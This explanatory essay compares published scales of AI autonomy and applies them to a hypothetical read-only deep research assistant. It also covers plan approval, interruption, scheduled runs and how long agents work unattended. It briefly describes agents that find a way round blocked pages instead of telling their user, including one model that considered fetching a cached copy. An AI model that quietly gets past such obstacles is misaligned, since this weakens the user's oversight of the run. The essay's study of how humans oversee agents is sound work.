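Researchers have published several scales for rating how autonomous an AI system is. Deep research ranks near the bottom of some and near the top of others, and rating one product on all of them helps show why. The example here is a hypothetical deep research assistant that shows its user a plan to edit, searches the public web, accepts interruptions during the search and returns a cited report. It is read-only, meaning it can fetch information but can't change files, accounts or websites. ChatGPT's deep research works roughly like this when the user hasn't connected it to other software.

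### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues number their levels L1 to L5 and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine one agent handling the same request at each level. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate programs on a computer it shares with the user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

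At L1, the user is the operator and does the research, with help from the agent on demand. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts working on a dataset. The user does the planning and makes judgements such as which data sources are more reliable.

At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The user then divides up the work, giving the agent the reading and summarising but keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and can add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any point, for instance if the agent starts making up references.

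The L3 agent does most of the planning and work, and the user advises it as a consultant. The user can't edit the plan directly but can ask for changes. In the example, the user wants to review the research questions before the agent looks for data, so the agent drops that step from its plan. During the search, it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and have it redo a step.

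At L4, the user is only an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. Before the run, the user can list the actions that need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent then asks for any passwords it needs, skips any other articles it can't open and chooses its own datasets. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format and waits for a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

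The L5 user is an observer who can only read a log of the agent's activity or switch the agent off. The agent changes its plan as it reads. It downloads government data, writes code to analyse it and turns the findings into a polished, formal report. When something blocks the agent, it keeps trying or finds a way round.

Feng and colleagues suggest L4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions and L1 for high-stakes expert work. A deep research run can involve both kinds of decision. Most choices about which page to read matter little, but a few, such as which survey to use when the right figure is missing, can change the recommendation.

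They list Gemini Deep Research at L3, based on public releases and demos as of June 2025. They don't explain the rating, but it probably reflects the plan, which the user could revise before the search. After approving the plan, the user waited a few minutes for the report. Gemini didn't ask questions during that wait, as the L3 agent does about the literature, so it looked like an L3 product during planning and more like L4 or L5 during the search.

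The read-only product fits L3 better, because its user can also interrupt the search and ask for changes. The user edits the plan directly, which is a feature of L2, but can't take over some of the searches, and the product mostly handles obstacles alone. When a page seemed to block OpenAI's model during its search for the *Scientific Reports* paper, the model considered looking for a cached copy, whereas an L2 agent would have told its user about the problem. If the developer removed the plan and the option to interrupt, the same model with the same tools would be at L5, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision.

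They define the user as whoever sends the request, which can be another AI system. If a company's chatbot requested the report and commented on the plan, the product would still operate at L3 with no person involved. An L3 rating therefore doesn't show that a person has any say in the research.

### The same levels in the AI Agent Index and a risk framework

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) uses the same scale in a survey of 30 prominent agents. Feng worked on both papers. The index records 45 pieces of information about each agent, drawn from public documents and demos. Its compilers didn't run experiments on how the agents behave.

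They note that autonomy can vary a lot within a single product, and give ordinary chat at L1 and deep research at L3 to L5 as their example. They don't explain the range for deep research, but it may reflect differences between products, since some let users review a plan and others don't. At L3 the user helps shape the research, while at L5 the user can only stop it, so a buyer would still have to check the particular product and its settings.

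To enter the index, an agent had to meet four criteria for agency:

- **Autonomy:** it operates at L2 or above.
- **Goal complexity:** it can pursue a high-level goal, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

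The read-only product would probably meet every criterion except environmental interaction, which requires write access. This is an inference, because Staufer and colleagues don't assess deep research separately. They apply the criteria to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as whole products, which have other tools as well.

A code sandbox makes the inference less certain, because a model that writes and runs Python there has a kind of write access to a computer. However, the criterion also requires substantial changes to the agent's environment, and a calculation in an isolated sandbox makes hardly any. If the inference is right, a product could have L5 autonomy and still not count as an agent under the index.

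*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which helps organisations sort AI systems by risk, also uses Feng and colleagues' levels. It gives deep research agents as the example of "autonomous agents", one of its seven types of system, and places that type mostly at L5. But deep research also fits the framework's description of "knowledge assistants", tools that help people retrieve and synthesise information, which it places at around L1 to L2.

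The choice of type could affect the risk rating, because ARC treats every L5 system as high-risk, whereas a typical knowledge assistant comes out as medium-risk. Liu and colleagues recommend assessing the specific system instead of relying on its type. This matters here because their illustrative scores for autonomous agents are based on examples such as systems that resolve customer service tickets, which can do far more than a research assistant.

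Assessed directly under ARC, the read-only product would get the lowest of three scores for action authority, which is for systems that are "read-only or advisory". It could still be rated high-risk, because the highest score on any one of ARC's twelve risk dimensions makes the whole system high-risk. Reaching third-party systems gets the highest score on one dimension, and an assessor might decide that searching the public web counts.

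### Measuring the level with a test

These ratings all come from people reading descriptions of products. Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation. It gives the agent a benchmark task and a helper, who can be a person or another AI system, and gradually increases the help until the agent succeeds:

```
choose the tasks and a pass mark T

for help in [none, approvals, advice, shared work, full direction]:
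    run the agent with a user who gives this much help
    record what the user does
    if the agent reaches T on the tasks:
        stop

none            -> L5
approvals       -> L4
advice          -> L3
shared work     -> L2
full direction  -> L1
```

The evaluator uses the record of the last round to assign the level. Rating an agent L1 takes five rounds, so to run fewer, the evaluator can start at the level they expect. If the agent passes, the evaluator tries again with less help, and if it fails, with more.

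The LongCat team's comparison of deep research products resembles the opening round, because each system received only the task prompt. ChatGPT's overall score on DeepResearch Bench II was 47.16, and LongCat's own system scored 51.35. An evaluator who set the pass mark at 45 would rate both systems L5, even though ChatGPT appears to give its user much more say in the run. With a pass mark of 50, LongCat would still be L5, but ChatGPT would go on to a round with a helper. OpenAI could then raise ChatGPT's rating to L5 by improving the model, without changing how the product consults its user.

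Feng and colleagues' test is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. By that claim, a capable agent that must consult its user has low autonomy, but the test would still rate it L5 if it could pass alone.

Suppose instead that the product won't start until someone responds to its plan. It would fail the first round because nobody is there to respond. In the next round, the helper would click "approve", the search would run, and the product would be rated L4 if the report were good enough. But its designers also let the user rewrite the plan at that step, which is closer to L3. The test can't detect this because it stops at the smallest amount of help that works.

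The problem seems to come from combining two measurements. Feng and colleagues say an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure measures how much it needs. The first depends largely on the agent's design and the second largely on its capability. An evaluator could measure requests by keeping a helper available in every run and counting how often the agent consults them, whether or not it needs to. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as an early idea, so there is room to change it.

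Measuring how much an agent needs its user's involvement is still useful for judging risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an L5 agent that can earn money alone and an L4 agent that can do so after a simple approval pose similar risks in practice. Similarly, if a deep research product does just as well when its user approves every plan unread, the plan step offers little protection against a careless user.

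The choice of measurement would matter more if developers needed a rating to sell their products. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to a third party, such as a government institute, along with an "autonomy case" containing evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool, such as one that could edit a database.

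An L3 certificate would assure buyers that the read-only product always consults its user. Google's developer product couldn't get one while plan review remained optional, because the certificate has to cover the most autonomous setting. But if certifiers used the assisted evaluation as written, a capable product could be rated L4 or L5 no matter how carefully it consulted its user. Developers would then have less reason to build in consultation.

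### Rating each stage of the work separately

A single autonomy level has to cover everything a system does, from choosing a search term to recommending a country. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead rate four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and leave another entirely to a person. Their work comes from research on how people use machines in settings such as cockpits and air traffic control.

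One scale of automation for decisions and actions has ten levels. Liu and colleagues note that the idea goes back to a scale Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea vehicles remotely. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 3 it narrows the options to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and by level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

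In the run for the translation app, information gathering was highly automated because the model chose the searches and the pages. The analysis was also highly automated, because the model accepted survey figures that didn't quite match the question and rated each country's interest. The decision about where to launch was at about level 3, because the model ranked five countries highest. A report that recommended only Japan would be at level 4. The action stage wasn't automated, because the model took no part in launching the app.

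Karnofsky's and Branwen's definitions differ on whether choosing what to read counts as acting, and this approach helps with that question. In the four-stage model, opening a page is part of information gathering, so someone can rate the product as highly automated at that stage without implying that it can act on its recommendations.

The ratings depend on which decision the assessor is rating. The developer decided where to launch, but the model chose which surveys to rely on and used them without asking. For the choice of surveys, the product is closer to level 8, where the computer acts and tells the person only if asked, because a user can open ChatGPT's activity history but doesn't have to.

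Rating the stages separately also shows why making the final decision may protect a person less than it seems to. A mistake in gathering information can carry through the analysis and the ranking before the developer decides anything. The developer can still reject Japan, but can't easily account for a better survey that the model never opened.

### Sorting conversations by how people use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations rather than products. It sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for changes to the result, such as a more casual version of an email. The other three count as augmentation: working on a task with Claude over several turns ("task iteration"), asking for explanations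 ("learning") and getting feedback on one's own work ("validation").

Anthropic (2026) gave the last full set of figures in its January report, which covers Claude.ai, the consumer product:

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

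In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly by February. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the February figure at 53%. The June edition gives no new overall split, and in November Anthropic still gave 26 June as the date of the dashboard's last update. The overall shares don't show how people use Claude's Research feature.

A one-shot research request would usually be classed as directive, which is a form of automation. The translation app's developer asked for a table and recommendations, and received them without further discussion. If the developer had then asked for an extra column, the conversation would probably have become a feedback loop, which is still automation.

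But a request to understand something is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues' example begins "Help me understand", and the index might count it as learning, which is augmentation. In Anthropic's January analysis, words such as "create" and "draft" were typical of the tasks and requests in directive conversations, while "help" and "explain" were typical of learning. Two very similar runs could therefore fall into opposite categories because the users phrased their requests differently.

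A conversation also doesn't show what the person does afterwards. Staufer and colleagues used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help find 95 candidates for their index. Human experts then checked the candidates against the criteria and chose the final 30. A request for a list of agents would look like automation to anyone who saw only the conversation, but it was augmentation in the context of building the index, because the researchers still decided which agents to include.

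In June, Anthropic (2026) also reported ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much Claude decided for itself. Calculations and translations scored lowest, and apps, games and presentations were among the highest. Across all conversations, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

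Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range family of models, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. This gives some support to Feng and colleagues' view that a product's design affects autonomy separately from the model's capability. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code.

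The June report also bears on whether automation leaves people understanding less, which matters for Engelbart's idea of augmentation. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their conversations. Of those surveyed, 68% said they learned more when using AI, and people who used Claude in more automated ways were about as likely to say so as everyone else. These are self-reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills could be eroding anyway. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that someone who delegates a search learns nothing from the resulting report.

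### Other scales that use similar words

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality of abilities. The read-only product would score low on efficacy because it changes nothing outside the run. It would score higher on generality because it can research almost any subject, though it always produces a similar kind of report.

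Lassiter and Bent's five levels of autonomy adapt a scale for self-driving cars. At level 3, "intermediate autonomy", a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 4, it can do every task alone in certain circumstances. The read-only product is at level 3 if approving the plan counts as a critical decision, and arguably at level 4 if it doesn't.

Staufer and colleagues equate this intermediate level with L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user does a share of the work. Their description of the level seems closer to L3, where the agent plans and carries out most tasks and the user contributes expertise and preferences. Someone converting between the scales could easily be off by a level.

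The names of levels can be misleading too. Lassiter and Bent also summarise a scale from a 2023 paper on artificial general intelligence by Morris and colleagues. Its level 2, "AI as a consultant", covers AI that plays a substantial role but only when a person calls on it, which describes deep research well. In Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is the user's role at L3.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, bases its levels of autonomy on who decides whether to act. A system has "no-action autonomy", the lowest level, if it can make recommendations but only a person can decide whether to act on them. The read-only product belongs at this level, no matter how long it searches or how many sources it chooses.

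| Scale | What it rates | Result for the read-only product | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L3 | Removing the plan and the option to interrupt |
| AI Agent Index, autonomy | The user's role, for deep research in general | L3 to L5 | Rating one product and its settings |
| AI Agent Index, agency criteria | Whether a system qualifies for the index | Probably doesn't qualify | Write access |
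| ARC | Risk, partly by type of system | Mostly L5 as an autonomous agent, L1 to L2 as a knowledge assistant | The type the assessor chooses |
| Assisted evaluation | The least help needed to pass | L4 or L5 if the report passes without advice | A harder task or a higher pass mark |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation at each of four stages | High for gathering and analysis, fairly low for the final decision, none for action | Letting it carry out its recommendations |
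| Economic Index | The pattern of one conversation | Usually automation | A request for an explanation, or work over several turns |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four properties of an agent | Intermediate or high autonomy, low efficacy | Which decisions count as critical |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 2 of 5 | Starting or leading work without a request |
| OECD | Who decides whether to act | Lowest level | Permission to act |

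The scales place the same product differently mainly because they measure different things. The product ranks in the middle for how much say the user has during a run, at the bottom for what it can do to the outside world, and towards the top for how much it can do without help. These results are compatible, and averaging them would hide the differences.

Differences between products explain some of the remaining disagreement, even among people using the same scale. Feng and colleagues rated one product that showed its plan, whereas the AI Agent Index gave a range for deep research in general. A level is therefore informative only when given with the scale, the product and its settings. Google's developer product, for example, can be at L3 with plan review on and close to L5 with it off.

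## Who sets the goal

Reviewing the plan lowers a product's autonomy rating because it gives the user more say in the run's goal. A goal includes a question (what to find out), a plan (which sub-questions and sources to pursue, and how deeply) and a standard (what would make the answer good). In the translation run, the developer set the question, some of the plan by listing the figures for the table, and a little of the standard by asking for a table. The developer didn't say whether a good market meant many potential users or users who would pay. Ranking the countries required some definition of a good market, so the model supplied one.

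A user sets a deep research assistant's goal by asking the question, but that isn't enough to make the assistant a tool. By that test, very little would count as an agent, because someone who tells a system to launch the app in Japan has also set its goal. It is more informative to look at who sets the plan and the standard for the work, and users usually leave most of both to the assistant.

The standard affects the search as well as the writing. *How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a talk by two leaders of Google's Gemini Deep Research team, gives the example of due diligence on a company. A general reader wants to know what the company does and how it compares with its rivals. A banker wants detailed financials and a discounted cash-flow model, which values a company by the cash it is expected to produce. Both could type the same question, but the banker's report needs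 different sources. Sridhar and Selvan presented this kind of tailoring as something the product would do in future.

### What people leave out of a request

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an open-source deep research agent. They examined the 203 cases where a researcher read an answer and then rewrote the request. In 176 of these, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. The first version left out the scope, such as a time period or a population, in 45% of the 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison, in 33%. Because the sample contains only rewritten requests, it shows what tends to be missing from incomplete first requests, but not how often first requests are incomplete.

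A request that omits its scope mostly leaves a gap in the plan, while one that omits a preference leaves a gap in the standard for judging the report. Omitting a specific term can make the question itself unclear. Wen and colleagues measured the effect by giving three agents benchmark questions with and without such details, for instance replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Removing even one key detail could significantly reduce how well a report met the original requirements, but the citations supported their claims about as often as before. A user who opened every link could therefore fail to notice that the report answers a somewhat different question.

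The agents' searches also drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. Even when an agent identified missing information, it often continued without asking the user about it. The commercial products may do better, because this experiment left out their steps for asking questions or showing a plan.

### Clarifying questions

The simplest way to recover missing details is to ask for them, and ChatGPT may do this before a run. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much asking helps. They shortened 100 detailed research requests by 10% to 90% and ran seven models on them with and without the chance to ask. A model that could ask got one round of questions while planning, up to three during the research and one before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from a finished report that the tested model couldn't see. The score, out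 of 100, measured how closely the tested model's report matched the finished one.

Asking questions raised all seven models' scores, by 6.39 points on average. It improved the result in 74.4% of cases and made it worse in 19.9%, so the benefit depends on what the agent asks and how it uses the answer. Asking also usually cost more. The average cost of a report rose from $0.99 to $2.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from $0.47 to $0.59 for GPT-5.1.

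Real users would probably see smaller gains. The simulated user in *IDRBench* always had a finished report to consult, whereas a person may not yet know which aspects of a topic matter. The junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study added their missing details only after they had read an answer. Asking them about scope earlier would have helped if they already knew what they wanted and had not typed it, but if they worked it out from reading the answer, they might only have guessed.

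### Approving the plan

Gemini's team had this problem in mind when it chose to show users a plan instead of only asking questions. In Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a February 2025 podcast interview, Selvan and Sridhar gave the example of a user who types "tell me about batteries". The user might want recent advances or one particular battery chemistry. People new to a topic often don't know which questions to ask, so a draft plan shows them what the topic includes. They can correct the plan, and once they accept it, it serves as a "contract" for the run.

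In the Gemini app, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user sees the plan with the buttons "Edit plan" and "Start research". In Google's developer interface, plan approval is a setting called collaborative planning, and it takes at least two calls. In Google's own example, about the company's TPU chips, it takes three:

```
call 1   request: research Google's TPUs
         collaborative planning: on     -> returns a plan

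call 2   request: more on rival hardware, less on history
         collaborative planning: on     -> returns a revised plan

call 3   request: the plan looks good
         collaborative planning: off    -> does the research
```

Calls 2 and 3 each include the identifier of the previous call, so the agent can match the message to the right plan. A developer can repeat the second call until the plan is right, or skip it. Turning the setting off in the third call approves the plan. If the developer leaves the setting out of the first call, the agent starts researching at once without showing a plan. Even with the setting on, a program could send the approval automatically, so approval doesn't prove that a person read the plan.

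Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published figures on how often users edit plans. The best available evidence is what the Gemini team told Latent Space. In early tests nobody edited the plan, although users could do so by typing a reply. The team added a button to draw attention to the option, and still found that "most people hit start". The team was recalling one product's first months and gave no figures, and users' habits may have changed since.

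People who press start without editing the plan may have read it and found nothing to change. The Gemini team thought that seeing the plan was useful even then, because it helped users understand why they would get the report they got. But if most people did start without editing, the sub-questions in most runs came from the model's draft, even though users could have rejected it.

Plan approval also helps users shape the research plan more than the standard for judging the results. A list of topics such as "smartphone adoption" and "interest in languages" gives the translation app's developer no particular reason to think about what makes a market good. The developer could add an instruction to rank countries by likely revenue, but would have to think of it unprompted.

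### Interrupting a run

Some decisions can't go into a plan because they only come up during the search. Latent Space noted at the time that the first versions of Gemini's and OpenAI's products locked the user out during a run. In November 2025 OpenAI added an "Update" button that let users give ChatGPT new context during a long query without restarting it, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. Since February 2026, deep research users have been able to interrupt and redirect a run. They can do this at any point and can also change which sources the assistant may access, according to OpenAI's current help page.

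A user who interrupts can change both the plan and the standard. If the developer had seen the model fall back on the European survey on foreign languages, they could have asked it to leave the cell blank instead. But they would have had to be watching at that moment and understand why the survey mattered. A user who steps away until the report is ready does not benefit from the option to interrupt.

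OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often people interrupt runs either. Many other products may not let users interrupt at all. *InterDeepResearch* (2026), which describes a system built for continuous collaboration, reports that most deep research systems involve the user only at the first query and the final report.

### After the user steps away

If a user does leave, their initial request has to guide the whole run. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a request does this. They wrote pairs of requests that differed only in one fact about the user. In one pair, a computer science student from Suzhou asks for a two-week backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia and describes their budget, travel habits and interests. One version ends with "Also, I am male" and the other with "Also, I am female".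 The first fact came from a user profile in an existing dataset, and the researchers invented the second. The agent received no further guidance after the request.

The main comparison had 110 pairs across 24 tasks and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Other models then read the agents' search requests and final recommendations, without being told which user each had come from, and judged which version of the fact they suited:

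```
score    = +1  suits version P of the fact only
           −1  suits version Q only
            0  suits both or neither

contrast = (score of the run for user P − score of the run for user Q) / 2
```

For recommendations, a contrast of 1 means each run's advice suited its own user and not the other. A contrast of 0 means no difference in direction, and a negative number means the advice pointed the wrong way. For searches, the score is an average over the search and page requests in a run.

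The average contrast was 0.15 for search requests and 0.83 for final recommendations. The user's fact usually changed the advice but was much less visible in what the agent searched for. Among the pairs whose searches showed no difference, 28 had recommendations that the judges could read clearly, and 27 of those 28 differed in the expected direction.

In an earlier, exploratory part of the study, the runs for both users looked into the same broad sub-problem in 363 of 390 comparisons. But they often divided their effort differently. In 41 of 57 sub-problems, effort differed more between the two users' runs than between repeated runs for the same user. So the agents seem to have worked from a similar list of topics for both users, adjusted how much attention each topic got, and done most of the visible tailoring when they wrote the advice.

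This is encouraging for anyone who sees deep research as a tool, because a stated priority can still shape the result of an unsupervised run. It is less encouraging if the priority should also have changed the search. A report for the banker could recommend what would interest a banker while relying on pages the model would have opened for anyone, and a reader would have trouble telling that the evidence wasn't chosen with the banker in mind.

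The agents may have considered their users despite the low figure for searches. Both backpackers need the same bus routes and hostel prices, so many of their searches should be identical. A single query also has little room for details about the user. When the researchers varied two facts at once, none of 266 requests reflected both, but 25 of 29 readable reports did. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores for searches and recommendations are on different scales, so we can't conclude that users influence the advice over five times as much as the search.

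The judges reached a usable reading for only 79.1% of the pairs on searches and 62.7% on recommendations, and only 55 pairs were readable on both. Among those 55, the contrast was 0.17 for searches and 0.83 for recommendations, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different sets of pairs. But the 0.83 would fall to roughly 0.5 if every pair with unreadable recommendations had shown no difference.

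A DeepSeek model did the main judging. It read each item twice, with the two versions of the fact in swapped order, and its judgment of a report counted only if both passes agreed. Models from other companies repeated some of the work. The human check was much more limited, with surviving records for only 13 items. Both main reviewers agreed with the model on the four items where it had given a firm answer, but they agreed with each other on only eight of the 13. The agents ran at their lowest reasoning settings on Chinese-language tasks, and many runs were short, so longer commercial runs might behave differently.

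Even a perfectly accurate measure of direction would be weak evidence of quality. An itinerary could suit the right backpacker but exceed their budget without affecting the score. The study also tested only facts the user had stated. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greater when the user leaves something unstated, because the model then relies on defaults learned in training.

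### When a schedule starts the run

The nightly due diligence job that Haas and Tadepalli suggest doesn't even need a person to type each request. Someone at the firm writes the instruction once, and a program sends it to the agent every night.

There is a good case that a person still sets the goal of a scheduled run. A manager who asks for a briefing every Monday has chosen its subject and timing, even if an assistant prepares it. The agent also does the same work in a scheduled run as it would if an analyst had typed the same request at that moment.

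The case against is that a person who asks a question usually wants the answer now, but a scheduled job can keep running after that person's needs have changed. The firm might drop a deal, or its main worry about a company might move from debt to a lawsuit. An analyst would then ask a different question, but the job would keep running the old one. Clarifying questions, plan approval and interruption all need someone to respond, so an unattended job normally uses none of them, and each night the model decides whatever the instruction left open.

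Another program may also choose the companies. For example, a screening tool might flag every firm whose share price has dropped by 20% and send each name to the research agent. The person who set this up chose a rule for producing questions and may never have heard of some of the companies. Triggers like this are already common in commercial products. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that an incoming email or Slack message can start a task, up to 720 times a day per user. These tasks aren't specifically for deep research, but the same issue arises because nobody thinks of 720 separate questions a day.

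OpenAI's rules for scheduled tasks provide some protection against running tasks that users no longer want. Inactive tasks may pause automatically, and a monitoring task can stop when it meets an end condition. A task also pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. But connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user never set up. OpenAI chose the question for this update, though the user can pause or delete it.

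ChatGPT Pulse, a feature OpenAI has since retired, went further. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the feature used past chats, memory and feedback to choose subjects, which it researched overnight. Someone who had asked about urban gardening and liked tomatoes might wake up to advice they hadn't requested on the best variety to grow. OpenAI says it learned from Pulse that proactive features work best when, among other things, users can steer them, and it moved daily updates into scheduled tasks. One replacement it suggests is a task that asks for useful ideas based on past chats and emails, so the user sets the schedule but ChatGPT still chooses the subject.

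The same is true of "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a user gives a dot a goal and says what it may do on its own, and the dot keeps working between conversations. If the goal were to keep the firm informed about possible acquisitions, the dot would have to decide each day what to find out, whereas the nightly job can repeat a question that a person wrote in full.

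A standing instruction seems to count as a person's goal if it fixes the question and someone still wants the answer. Google's example qualifies if the analysts choose the companies and can change or stop the job. That is doubtful if a program picks the companies or nobody remembers why the reports arrive. A firm can check that someone still wants the reports by giving each job an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to request it again every few months.

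People can also set more of the plan and the standard for a scheduled job than for an ordinary request. Few users will spend an hour specifying a report they need once. But a firm that runs a job every night has good reason to write down which filings to read, how to treat missing accounts and what would make a company worth a closer look, and to revise the instructions when the first reports disappoint.

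## How long the assistant works unattended

Nobody steers the agent once a nightly job starts, however carefully the firm wrote its instructions. A system that works unattended for an hour seems more like an agent than one that answers in a second, so how long a system works unattended is another possible test of whether it is an agent. But "how long" can mean the clock time of the run, the time a person would need for the same task, or the number of decisions the system makes between human inputs. People often quote one of these as if it were another.

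| Measure | Figures for deep research |
|---|---|
| Clock time | 5 to 30 minutes for ChatGPT at launch; usually under 20 minutes for Google's developer product, with a limit of 60 |
| Time a person would need | Roughly four hours in OpenAI's example about glassy polymers |
| Decisions between human inputs | About 80 in a typical run of Google's product and up to about 160 on Max, counting only searches |

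Google requires developers to run its agent in the background. A program sends the request, immediately receives an identifier and uses it to check later whether the report is ready, so the program doesn't have to stay connected. If it does follow the run live, its connection may time out after 600 seconds, but the research continues and the program can reconnect.

The four hours are OpenAI's figure for the time one researcher saved, so they are weak evidence about a typical run. The number of searches understates how many decisions are made, because the system also chooses pages, judges sources and decides when to stop. Google estimates that a demanding run on Max makes about twice as many searches as a typical run on the faster version, but processes about 3.6 times as much input.

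News coverage of OpenAI's own researchers shows how easily agents' runtime gets confused with the work they do. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by the company's human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, apparently about the same figure, describes it as 3.1 times as much agent runtime and notes that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching gain in scientific output. An agent that runs for three days without making progress still adds to the runtime.

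### How long coding agents run in practice

Companies don't appear to have published data on how deep research runs vary in length. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), but its data on running time come from Claude Code, so they cover programming rather than research reports.

Anthropic measured the length of turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the roughly three months to early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

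Deep research runs are long compared with Claude Code turns. A 30-minute run would have lasted longer than at least 99.9% of those turns at the start of that period. This is partly because of how the products are designed, since people use Claude Code in short, frequent exchanges, while a deep research assistant has little need to stop between the plan and the report.

Anthropic warns that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A better model may finish the same work sooner, and subagents can do several parts of it at once. Either can shorten turns without giving the user more control. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, and changes in who uses the product also affect the measured length.

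The increase was also smooth across model releases. If capability alone had caused it, each new model should have produced a jump, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, harder tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

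In the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the pattern could also arise because some users disliked the default approval requests and turned them off, or because experienced users attempt tasks that need more correction.

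On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for pausing, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In the translation run, a pause like this could have let the developer decide whether to use the European survey.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes mistakenly labeled them as involving a human. The study rated only 0.8% of all these calls as irreversible.

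Users of deep research may not learn to supervise in the same way. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to learn when to step in. A user watching the list of searches can see which pages the model opened, but has to read them to know whether it drew the right conclusion.

### Time horizons measure difficulty

Headlines about AI that can work for hours or days often refer to a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

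```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

t = time a human expert needs for the task
H = the agent's 50% time horizon
k = how sharply success falls as tasks get longer
```

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to finish such a task, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

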